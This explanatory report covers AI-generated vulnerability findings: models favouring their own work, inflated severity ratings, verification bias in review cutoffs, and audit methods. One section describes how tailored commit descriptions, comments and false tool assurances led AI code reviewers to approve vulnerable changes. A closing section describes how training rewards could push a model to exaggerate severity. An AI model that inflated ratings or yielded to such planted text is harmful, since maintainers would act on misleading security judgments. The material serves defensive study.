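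In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate a proposal for security software that ran on either GPT or Gemini. When they told the model it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT version 5.74 and the Gemini version 5.62. When they told it that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. The differences are small, but in both cases the model gave the higher score to the version that matched the name it had been given.

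### Why models underrate their own risks but overrate their own findings

Claude's vulnerability reports seem to show the opposite of self-attribution bias, because reviewers lower the severity ratings much more often than they raise them. However, Khullar and colleagues tested models on judging the risk of their own actions, whereas Claude was judging flaws in other people's code.

A single bias could explain both results. A model that judges its own work too favourably would underrate the risk of its patch, because a safe patch looks better, and overrate the severity of its finding, because a serious vulnerability makes the report look better. The extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured fits this explanation, since a model that is too sure of its own report might treat a possible consequence as established. Nobody has published a test of this explanation on vulnerability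 findings.

But models also overrate flaws that other people found. Feng and colleagues saw this with every model they tested on reports from the Huntr platform. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared models' advice on how urgently an organisation should act on known vulnerabilities with published decisions from CISA's Vulnrichment project. The models tended to recommend more urgent action than CISA did, possibly because they reacted to incomplete information. A bias towards their own work can't explain these errors, so the tendency to assume the worst must account for at least some of the overrating.

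Reviewing mostly the findings that Claude rated highly also exaggerates the pattern. This selection can't fully explain it, though, because Feng and colleagues didn't choose their reports by the models' ratings.

A model might also rate more vulnerabilities as serious if its training rewarded it for finding serious ones or its prompt asked for important bugs. No published experiment has varied the reward or the prompt and measured the effect on severity ratings. Testing for deliberate misrating would require different experiments.

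An experiment could test whether models overrate their own findings in particular or overrate severity in general. Two models would each search the same code, and experts would rate all the findings without seeing the models' ratings. Each model would rate its own findings twice, once in the session that produced them and once in a new session. It would also rate the other model's findings in a new session. If models overrate their own findings in particular, the ratings from the original session should exceed the experts' by the most. If they overrate severity in general, all the ratings should be too high by about the same amount.

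### Whether a separate judge helps

Starting a new conversation is an easy and effective remedy for self-attribution bias. In the code test, the model's AUROC was 0.99 in this format. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration without further training by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. A scanner that rates each finding in the session that discovered it could instead rate it in a new one.

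A fresh copy isn't necessarily better at spotting mistakes, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Reviewers that started fresh had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for those that stayed in the original session. That difference could easily be due to chance. The fresh reviewers clearly outperformed only those that reviewed a second time in the same session, which scored 21.7%.

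Using a different model for the second review may help more. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared pairs of reviews of the same material, which was most likely written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, because the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

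These results need repeating. Song was the only author and excluded one set of reviews after finding that 92% of its text also appeared in the script that had saved the results. Also, the reviewers looked for errors but did not rate their severity.

*RuleForge* (2026) describes a separate judge used in everyday security work. The system writes rules that detect attacks on websites, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then estimates the probability that each rule has particular faults, such as detecting something that tends to accompany the attack instead of the attack itself. The developers checked calibration the right way, by comparing the judge's stated confidence with how often it was right. However, they compared its reasoning with human reasoning on only nine rules, and the two matched on six.

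A second model can't correct a mistake that it shares with the first. Song cites a study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more of their errors in common. The six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested on CVSS also shared many of their errors.

Anthropic already has another copy of Claude check each finding, and many inflated ratings still reached the reviewers in May. But that copy isn't asked to rate severity, so its record doesn't show how well a fresh copy would rate it.

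How a team sets up the second judge probably matters as much as which model it uses. A judge that sees only the first model's report will miss whatever the report missed, so it also needs to see the code and how people deploy the software. The team should leave out the first model's rating, which could influence the judge, and any mention of who wrote the report. The judges that Chae and colleagues tested gave lower scores to work labelled as another model's, so such a label could replace an inflated rating with one that is too low.

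## What a severity cutoff hides, and how to check it

A team can't read every finding, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to read. The simplest is to read only those the model rates high or critical. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of 1,868 findings with those of review firms. The rule works very well on these findings. People would read 1,430 of them, including 1,373 of the 1,411 that the firms rated high or critical, a recall of 97.3%.

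The other 438 findings would go unread. Firms rated 38 of them high or critical, a false omission rate of 8.7%. Five of the 38 were critical. Findings Claude rated "low" were no safer to skip than those it rated "medium". Firms rated 3 of the 34 "low" findings and 35 of the 404 "medium" findings high or critical, about 9% of each group, although 34 findings are too few for a precise figure.

### Verification bias

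The 97.3% comes only from findings that somebody chose to review, and Claude's rating influenced that choice. This causes what medical researchers call verification bias, an error that arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many cancers the blood test misses.

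Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how large the error can be with an imaginary cancer scan:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers the biopsies found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients in the group | 67 | 50 |

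Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But most patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, and only a tenth of those with a normal scan did. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

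Reviewers checked Claude's findings even more unevenly. By 22 May, they had assessed 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202 findings that Claude rated high or critical. According to Help Net Security, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings in total, so they can have reviewed only about 150, or roughly 1%, of the 16,817 that Claude rated lower. Echo, which gathered these figures, warned that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample.

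### The cutoff applied to all of Claude's findings

The scan calculation also works for a severity cutoff:

Recall = (*N*₁ × *r*₁) / (*N*₁ × *r*₁ + *N*₂ × *r*₂)

*N*₁ is the number of findings above the cutoff and *r*₁ is the share of them that are severe. *N*₂ and *r*₂ are the same figures for findings below it.

In May, *N*₁ was 6,202 and *N*₂ was 16,817. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the high and critical ratings they checked. At that rate, the cutoff would catch about 3,870 severe findings. If 8.7% of the findings below the cutoff were also severe, as in November's table, the cutoff would miss about 1,460, and recall would be 73%.

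This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it mixes two samples. The 62.4% covers only Mythos Preview and counts false positives, whereas the 8.7% includes later models and probably few or no false positives. The result also depends heavily on the second figure:

| Share of lower-rated findings that are severe | Severe findings missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 | 96% |
| 2% | 340 | 92% |
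| 5% | 840 | 82% |
| 8.7% | 1,460 | 73% |
| 15% | 2,520 | 61% |

For recall to stay at 97.3%, only about 0.6% of the lower-rated findings could be severe.

The true share is probably below 8.7%. November's table covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and a finding is more likely to be included if a firm raises it to high. Some candidates below the cutoff will also turn out not to be vulnerabilities. But firms that saw Claude's "medium" may have been reluctant to raise it, which would make the 8.7% too low. Even if the true share were 2%, the rule would hide hundreds of severe flaws, so the share is worth measuring more precisely.

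### Checking a random sample

Measuring what a severity cutoff hides requires people to review a random sample of the findings below it. If reviewers instead chose the findings that were easiest to reproduce, they would mostly get memory errors and learn little about logic flaws.

Suppose reviewers check 300 findings drawn at random from a pool and none is severe. If 1% of the pool were severe, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the severe share is no higher than about 1%. This follows the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* checks that find nothing severe. Thirty such checks rule out only rates above about 10%, while a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%.

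For the May findings, a limit of 1% would mean at most about 170 missed severe flaws and a recall of at least 96%. A single severe finding among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the true rate were 8.7%, reviewers would expect to find about 26 severe flaws, and the 95% range for that rate would be about 6% to 12%. Recall would then be between 65% and 79%. That range is wide, but even its upper end would mean the cutoff was hiding about a fifth of the severe flaws.

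An audit of 300 findings would be feasible, since firms had already reviewed 6,376 by November. A much smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and none of the examined participants who had tested negative had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected recall would have fallen to 70%.

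Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If reviewers recognise only 80% of severe flaws, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the share of severe flaws at 1.25% instead of 1%. If they wrongly call 2% of minor bugs severe, they will report about six severe findings even when the sample contains none, so a second reviewer should check each severe verdict. The team can also mix the sample into the ordinary queue and remove the model's ratings, so that reviewers don't assume these findings are minor.

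### Sampling risky groups more heavily

A team often has some idea where the misses are, so it can split the findings below the cutoff into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. This method is called stratified sampling.

Suppose that of 16,800 lower-rated findings, 4,000 are in code that handles data from the internet and 12,800 are in other code. Reviewers check 150 from each group and find 15 severe flaws in the first and three in the second. Those rates, 10% and 2%, suggest about 400 severe flaws in the first group and 256 in the second. The total is 656, or 3.9% of all the findings. Dividing the 18 severe flaws by the 300 findings checked would give 6%, which is too high because the first group makes up half the sample but less than a quarter of the findings.

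The main benefit is learning where to lower the cutoff. Reading all the exposed findings would turn up a severe flaw about once in every ten reviews, compared with once in 50 for the others. However, splitting the sample too finely raises the limit for each group. If 300 clean checks come from four groups of 75, each group's limit is 4%, not 1%.

Anthropic may already have much of the data for a rough audit. By May, it had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports, of which Claude had rated 175 high or critical. The other 954 were below the cutoff, about six times as many as the lower-rated findings that firms had reviewed. Maintainers' ratings of those 954 would show how often Claude underrated flaws in a group that the firms did not select.

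This would not be a random sample, because the projects had asked for the reports. Maintainers also seem to rate severity lower than firms do, so the comparison would hide some misses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns about a similar problem in medicine, where a test looks more accurate than it is if researchers use a better reference test to check positive results than negative ones. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having firms rate a random share of the same 954.

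### Choosing a cutoff by cost

November's table also shows how many reviews each step down the scale would take, which a team can weigh against the loss from missing a severe flaw:

| People read | Reviews | Severe findings missed | Extra reviews per extra severe finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical only | 302 | 1,131 | 1.1 |
| High and critical | 1,430 | 38 | 1.0 |
| Medium and above | 1,834 | 3 | 11.5 |
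| Everything | 1,868 | 0 | 11.3 |

"Severe" here means that a firm rated the finding high or critical. A team willing to review 12 findings to avoid missing one severe one should read everything in this table, while a team willing to review only five should stop at high. No team has a good reason to stop at medium, because findings rated low turn out to be severe almost as often as those rated medium.

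If only 2% of lower-rated findings were severe, reviewers would have to check 50 of them, on average, to catch one severe finding. The audit estimates this percentage, which is needed to decide whether to review lower-rated findings.

The calculation also assumes that a team can buy more reviews, and Anthropic says it can't get enough of them. When reviewers are scarce, reading one finding means leaving another unread. In May, 4,450 findings that Claude rated high or critical were still waiting for review. Reviewers could expect to confirm about 62 severe flaws by reading 100 of those, but only about nine by reading 100 findings from below the cutoff, if 8.7% of them are severe. Reading the high and critical findings first was clearly right, even though Claude overrated many of them.

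That argument supports using a cutoff to order the queue, but not closing the findings below it. A team that marks them "reviewed by AI, low risk" is recording a verdict that nobody has checked, when the reason it skipped them was a shortage of reviewers. The argument also doesn't rule out an audit, which would take reviewers away from the main queue for only 300 findings and could change how the team handles thousands.

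### Decision trees

A cutoff reduces everything known about a finding to one label. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, published it in 2019. CISA's version asks:

- whether exploitation is active, only a public proof of concept exists, or neither
- whether attackers could automate the attack
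- whether the attack gives them partial or total control of the vulnerable component
- how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. Another version helps software suppliers decide how quickly to develop a fix.

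CISA's decision tree keeps each answer visible, so a reviewer can correct one fact without arguing about the whole rating. In the Temporal case, asking whether attackers could automate the attack would have drawn attention to the account and workflow IDs they needed. The tree recommends at most closer monitoring if attackers can't automate the attack, nobody is exploiting the flaw, and no proof of concept is public.

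SSVC was designed mainly for flaws that people have already confirmed. In CISA's tree, only active exploitation can lead to "Act", and a newly discovered flaw normally has no record of attacks. The tree also includes a question about mission, which the organisation running the software needs to answer, and a model scanning a library doesn't have that answer. The tree can still help a team order its queue if the team adapts it, for example by asking whether strangers can reach the code and whether the model has demonstrated an attack.

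A decision tree also depends on correct answers, and a model that misreads the code will get some of them wrong. In *Prompting the Priorities*, the models leaned towards urgency when answering SSVC's questions. Nobody has published a similar test on models' own findings. In any decision tree, a branch that leaves findings unread needs the same random audit as a severity cutoff.

### Asking a second rater

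Another option is to have a second model rate the findings below the cutoff and have a person review any it rates high or critical. Disagreement between the two raters is a sign that one of them may be wrong.

If the second model flagged 75% of the severe findings below the cutoff and 10% of the minor ones, it would flag about 29 of the 38 severe findings and 40 of the 400 minor ones that Claude rated medium or low in November's table. Reviewers would do 69 extra reviews, or 2.4 for each severe finding reviewed, compared with more than 11 if they read all 438.

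The benefit shrinks if the two models make the same mistakes, as models often do when they score CVE descriptions. If the second model flagged only 20% of the severe findings that Claude had underrated, reviewers would catch about eight in 48 reviews, and 30 would remain hidden. To learn whether the models share mistakes, a team has to review a random sample of the findings that both rated low, because it can't tell from how often the models agree.

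Running the same model several times is a cheaper way to find disagreement between ratings. Tenable saw Mythos Preview's severity rankings change between runs of the same prompt. A finding rated "high" once and "medium" four times is a good candidate for human review, but repeated runs won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Overrides for active exploitation

Some evidence should send a finding to a person whatever its severity rating. The clearest example is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy applies a seven-day deadline to such flaws even if the maintainer considers them minor, and Anthropic exempts these reports from its limits on how many findings it sends a project at once.

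This override works for an unread finding only if somebody connects the attack to that finding. News of an attack will usually name a product and perhaps a CVE, not an entry in Anthropic's queue. To find the match, a team could search its unread findings whenever CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities or a project publishes an advisory.

Matches would also let the team check its model's ratings. If an outside researcher reports a flaw that the model had already found and rated low, the team can compare that rating with the published one. These cases would overrepresent serious flaws, since people are more likely to publish those, but they could reveal kinds of flaw that the model underrates.

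An override takes effect only after an attack, so it limits the damage from a wrong rating but can't prevent the first attack. An audit can find the wrong rating before any attack happens.

### How Anthropic's review policy has changed

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every bug report before Anthropic sent it to a maintainer. They added that they might eventually need to relax this requirement, and promised to announce any change in advance. They said this right after reporting the 89% agreement on severity. That figure was a poor basis for deciding which findings could skip review, because it came mostly from bugs Claude had rated at the top of its scale.

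By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports, of which 1,129 (71%) were sent without further assessment. Anthropic said in an update that day that it sometimes did this at the request of maintainers, who would then know the reports were unchecked. The company may therefore not have regarded this as relaxing its rules.

The November dashboard lists 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without a firm checking them. It says direct reporting "also happens" when maintainers ask for it, which suggests that they did not ask for all 3,225. Anthropic's disclosure policy still describes its reports as "generally" reflecting findings confirmed by a human security researcher. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of these reports, and the dashboard does not show how many they checked.

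Anthropic is explicit about the lack of review in OSS Scanner, which it launched in October. In a test of an early version, penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, checked 97 findings from 48 projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Of these findings, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

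This is strong evidence that the scanner's most severe findings are real. But the scanner had rated all 97 high or critical, so the test can't show whether it rated other severe flaws too low. Meeting the disclosure criteria doesn't confirm a finding's severity rating either, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports can overstate severity.

The service partly addresses the missing-context problem by letting maintainers tell the scanner which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity under their project's rules. Anthropic intends it for projects that already keep up with verified high and critical reports, which is a reasonable restriction because maintainers have to do the checking themselves.

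Skipping review is easiest to defend when a report includes proof of the vulnerability. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who says a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it right away. A firm's check then mostly delays the fix. The argument for skipping review is weaker for a logic flaw that nobody has reproduced, and it doesn't apply to findings that nobody receives.

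### Who can correct a rating

Human review also affects the deadline for a fix. Under the rules Pogorelec describes, an unvalidated finding has no mandatory disclosure deadline, and the 90-day period may begin only once Anthropic has validated it and told the maintainer. The shorter deadlines that take effect in January also exclude findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings will follow.

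This protects maintainers from having to rush over a false alarm, but it also means that a severe flaw with a low rating can sit in a maintainer's inbox with no deadline for action. For validated reports, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30.

Some commercial tools put the human check at the end of the process. Anthropic, for example, promises that *Claude Security* will ship no fix without the user's approval. That guards against a bad patch, but a user who reads only the high and critical findings will never be asked to approve a fix for a vulnerability that the tool wrongly rated below high.

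Anthropic defers to maintainers on severity, which is sensible for reports they have received, because they can correct an inflated rating. But if Claude wrongly rates a flaw low and Anthropic leaves it in the queue, the maintainer, who is best placed to notice the mistake, doesn't know the finding exists.

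## How severity ratings can be manipulated

A severity rating can decide how much a finder earns, how urgently a vendor must act and whether anyone reviews a piece of code, so several groups can gain from a wrong one. Finders write the reports, vendors score their own products, programmers write the comments in their code, and almost anyone can create the public signals that EPSS uses. Developers who train a model to find vulnerabilities also shape its ratings through the behaviour they reward.

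### Finders who gain from high ratings

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and usually pay more for severe ones. The curl project offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. "That's why every report is labeled critical," Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Reporters lose nothing by using the label, and someone else has to disprove it.

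AI lets people write reports with almost no effort. Stenberg estimated that one in six reports to curl used to describe a real security flaw, but only one in 20 or 30 now does. One report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included faked debugger output. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes the same problem across bounty platforms, where maintainers spend hours disproving convincing reports that contain fabricated evidence.

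Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The project ended its bounty at the end of the month and threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. On 4 February, Stenberg said early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference.

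A few days of data aren't enough to settle that, but money is not the only motive. A member of Stenberg's audience said such reports had increased 600% at their project, which had never paid bounties. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that researchers also gain prestige by publishing new CVEs. Stenberg thinks many reporters sincerely believe what a chatbot tells them.

Companies that sell models gain publicity from severe findings too. Garrity notes that Anthropic's first report on Project Glasswing emphasised thousands of findings rated high or critical, and those totals rested largely on Claude's own ratings. That is a reason to want outside ratings, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic inflated the totals on purpose. In May, it published reviewers' verdicts that made Claude look worse.

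Rejecting every AI-written report would lose good ones. According to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of over 100 useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. Bounty platforms have instead made careless reporting harder. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites Bugcrowd's policy on low-quality AI submissions, a HackerOne requirement based on "signal", its measure of a reporter's track record, and Cantina's deposit system.

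Suppose reporters pay a deposit, which they lose if their report proves invalid. If one report in 25 is valid and a valid one earns $500, the average report earns $20, so a deposit of about $21 would make careless reporting unprofitable. For a $10,000 bounty at the same rate of valid reports, the deposit would need to be about $417. A deposit also doesn't stop someone who has found a real but minor flaw from calling it critical, unless the programme penalises exaggeration as well.

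Exaggerated reports can also mislead a model that does the triage. The models that Feng and colleagues tested tended to overrate bug bounty reports. Simple word-count classifiers, trained on about 4,000 other reports, did not tend to overrate the same reports. They rated 151 to 183 of the 240 reports medium, when only 94 were. The classifiers may have learned to discount dramatic wording, but they never correctly identified a critical flaw, so they would be no safer for triage.

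### Vendors that score their own products

A vendor can gain from a low score because a critical rating alarms customers and creates urgent work. Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanners, says it is no secret that vendors rate their own flaws conservatively, though this is a general claim and not a measurement.

The NVD's comparisons with other organisations give some evidence. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026) covers a company that scores its own products. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2026) and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ENISA as of 04/08/2026* (2026) cover public agencies in the US and the EU. The table adds the earlier figures for Mattermost:

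| Organisation | Scores its own products? | CVEs | CVSS answers that match the NVD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCL Software | Yes | 40 | 194 of 320 (60.6%) |
| Mattermost | Yes | 40 | 252 of 320 (78.8%) |
| CISA | No | 40 | 252 of 320 (78.8%) |
| ENISA | No | 6 | 45 of 48 (93.8%) |

Frequent disagreement with the NVD is not a sign of self-interest, since CISA has no product to protect and disagreed with the NVD exactly as often as Mattermost did. HCL has the lowest agreement, as one would expect if vendors bias their scores, but low agreement alone doesn't show that they do.

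The direction of the differences is more informative. For CVE-2025-31957, HCL rated the attack as complex and the loss of confidentiality as low. The NVD rated the attack as simple and the loss as high, because it found "no limiting factors" listed. If the flaw doesn't affect availability, HCL's answers give a score of 2.6 (low) and the NVD's give 5.7 (medium). But the NVD also raised one of CISA's answers for CVE-2024-10933, because its analyst found no sign that the attack needed a user's help. The NVD's habit of assuming the worst when a record lacks details therefore affects public agencies' ratings as well as vendors'.

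Inconsistency also explains some of the gap. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found widespread differences between NVD and CNA ratings, mostly over attack complexity, user interaction and impact. It also found that some CNAs gave different scores to flaws with identical descriptions and the same type of weakness, which a vendor that wanted low scores would have little reason to do.

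Outside scores aren't automatically right either. Sonatype, a software supply chain company, rescored CVEs and judged 62% of the NVD's scores too high and 34% too low, according to ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn't up to scratch anymore*. That leaves 4% correct, so Sonatype probably counted small differences as errors. Among the CVEs whose severity band changed, 83% moved down. If Sonatype is right that the NVD tends to score too high, some vendors' lower scores correct the NVD's errors.

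Vendors reply that they know their products and how customers deploy them, which is often true. In the Temporal case, the maintainers' knowledge of what an attacker needed justified a lower score, but their low estimate of the damage was harder to defend. Outsiders can check a vendor's claim about what an attacker needs if the vendor writes it down, and they can argue with its damage estimate if it publishes its rating for each metric.

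A better test would have independent analysts score the same flaws twice, first from the public record and then with the vendor's technical explanation. If their scores fell to the vendor's level the second time, the vendor's knowledge would explain the gap. Any remaining gap would be more suspicious. Such comparisons are rarer now that NIST has stopped routinely giving a second score to flaws that already have one.

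### Text that sways a model's judgment

A model that reviews code also reads the comments, the description of each change and the output of other tools. Someone who wants dangerous code to pass can put false reassurances in any of these. Researchers have mostly measured whether such reassurances make a model miss a vulnerability, not whether they make it rate the vulnerability as less severe.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and changed only its context, comparing reassuring and alarming versions of three cues. On their measure, changing the wording of the task shifted verdicts by an average of 33.2%, changing an earlier scan's verdict shifted them by 23.5%, and changing the code author's reputation shifted them by 18.4%. Verdicts on flaws that took reasoning to spot were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on flaws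 with an obvious pattern.

The cues made models more or less likely to report a vulnerability, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together, and models often changed their answer to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. In a simulated attack, reassuring context caused a model to miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected. Telling the model to ignore the context did not fix this.

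Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested the effect of wording on 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. The table shows how often each model reported a vulnerability after a neutral prompt, and after a prompt asserting that the file had no flaw of the relevant type:

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, reassured | Patched files, neutral | Patched files, reassured |
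|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini had flagged almost everything under the neutral prompt, so the sharp drop in its alarms reflects little loss of judgment. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant to the reassurance. Its alarms fell more on patched files than on vulnerable ones, so it became slightly better at telling them apart, but it also missed more real flaws, which is the more serious kind of error. Some alarms on patched files were correct, because those files contained other bugs.

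The researchers then tested two real review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on code changes that would bring back 33 known vulnerabilities. Standard false claims, such as that an expert had written the code, gave the attacker no reliable advantage and sometimes made approval less likely. Persuasive descriptions tailored to each change got 32 of the 33 approved at least once, though four of these had also passed without any misleading text. When the tools reviewed the approved changes again, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

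Removing the description, commit message and comments before the review restored detection. The only changes that still passed were the four that had passed without misleading text.

The results in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) are more reassuring. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reviewed 100 short pieces of vulnerable code with and without misleading comments. The comments changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This fits the failure of standard claims against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. It doesn't contradict the success of tailored text, because Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to a particular model.

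Thornton also found that stripping comments hurt weaker models, because it removed useful context along with the misleading comments. The best defense was to give the model warnings from static analysis tools, which check code without running it. Detection reached 96.9%, and the model caught 47% of the flaws it had previously missed. However, the test favored this defense, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could detect every flaw in it.

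The tools' output can mislead a model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models two kinds of false notes. False assurances claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. False assurances significantly lowered detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points, for four of the seven models in the main replication. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the study's 11 model configurations.

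The models often failed to check reassuring claims even when they could. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. A model is more likely to search for something when told it is missing than when told it is present.

This could matter a great deal for severity, because many of the claims that lower a rating are assurances. In the Webmin example, a false claim that the attacker needs an administrator's login would reduce the score from 9.8 to 7.2. A second false claim, that another user has to act, would reduce it to 6.8. If people review only findings rated high or above, nobody would open this one and notice the false claims.

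Liu and Gao reworded the prompt to present assurances as claims to verify. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 18 points in the first test but by only 7 points on new code, a gain that could have been due to chance. A second method worked better. It checked each claim in a separate step, then showed the model which ones the code contradicted. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs of functions. Another model, Qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The functions were short and most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so a modern agent that can explore the whole project may do better.

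A false assurance can reach a scanner in the same way as legitimate context, such as the warnings in curl's documentation or the severity rules that maintainers give Anthropic's OSS Scanner. A scanner that ignored all such text would repeat many of Claude's exaggerated ratings, so it needs to read the text and check the claims in it.

### Outsiders who fake signals for EPSS

EPSS scores depend partly on online discussion and published exploit code, which outsiders can fake. Someone might do this to draw attention to a flaw they discovered or to distract defenders from a more dangerous one. Empirical Security reports that Anthropic recently recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge in AI-found vulnerabilities, which may increase the incentive to manipulate the scores.

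In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) created false signs of discussion and exploit code for CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw with little public activity. Its exploitation score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and it moved from the 41st percentile to the 51st. These scores are almost certainly percentages, because a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation would rank far higher. The estimated probability therefore rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700.

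That change would hardly affect anyone's decisions, because the version 3 threshold of 0.36 (a 36% probability) is more than 250 times the manipulated score. The jump in rank looks larger because so many CVEs have tiny scores that a small change moves a flaw past thousands of others.

Ikar tested one flaw and had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the rise. He thinks this is unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. The test shows that tampering can probably move a score, but not that it can push a flaw to the top of the list. EPSS has had two new versions since then, and the effect of tampering on version 5 is unknown.

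An attacker can raise an EPSS score by faking signals, but lowering one would be harder, because the attacker would have to suppress information that other people had published. EPSS doesn't score a model's new findings, so tampering can't affect them.

### Training rewards tied to severity

A model can also learn to give wrong ratings if its training rewards them. Suppose developers award 10 points for a finding that reviewers confirm as high severity, 2 points for one they confirm as medium, and nothing if they change the rating. If a finding has a 30% chance of being high and a 70% chance of being medium, rating it high earns 3 points on average, while rating it medium earns 1.4. Training would therefore push the model to rate it high even though medium is more likely.

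Penalties can cause the opposite problem. If a confirmed severe finding earns 10 points and a rejected report loses 10, reporting raises the model's expected score only when the chance of confirmation is above 50%. Yet human review can be worthwhile at a chance of only 2%, as in the earlier example of a costly missed flaw. The model would learn not to report findings with a chance between 2% and 50%. A penalty of about 0.2 points would match the 2% threshold.

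Developers could avoid both problems by having the model state a probability and using the Brier score as the penalty. For a finding with a 30% chance of being severe, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Overstating the chance as 90% gives 0.57, and understating it as 0% gives 0.30, so the model does best by stating the true chance. This works only if reviewers also check findings that the model rated low and judge severity without being swayed by its report.

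These examples only illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe how any company trains its models. Researchers have documented that models overrate severity and that training tends to make them overconfident, but it is conjecture that rewards for severe findings caused the overrating. Feng and colleagues saw general-purpose models overrate the severity of flaws that other people had reported, so exaggeration alone doesn't show that a model has learned a motive to exaggerate.

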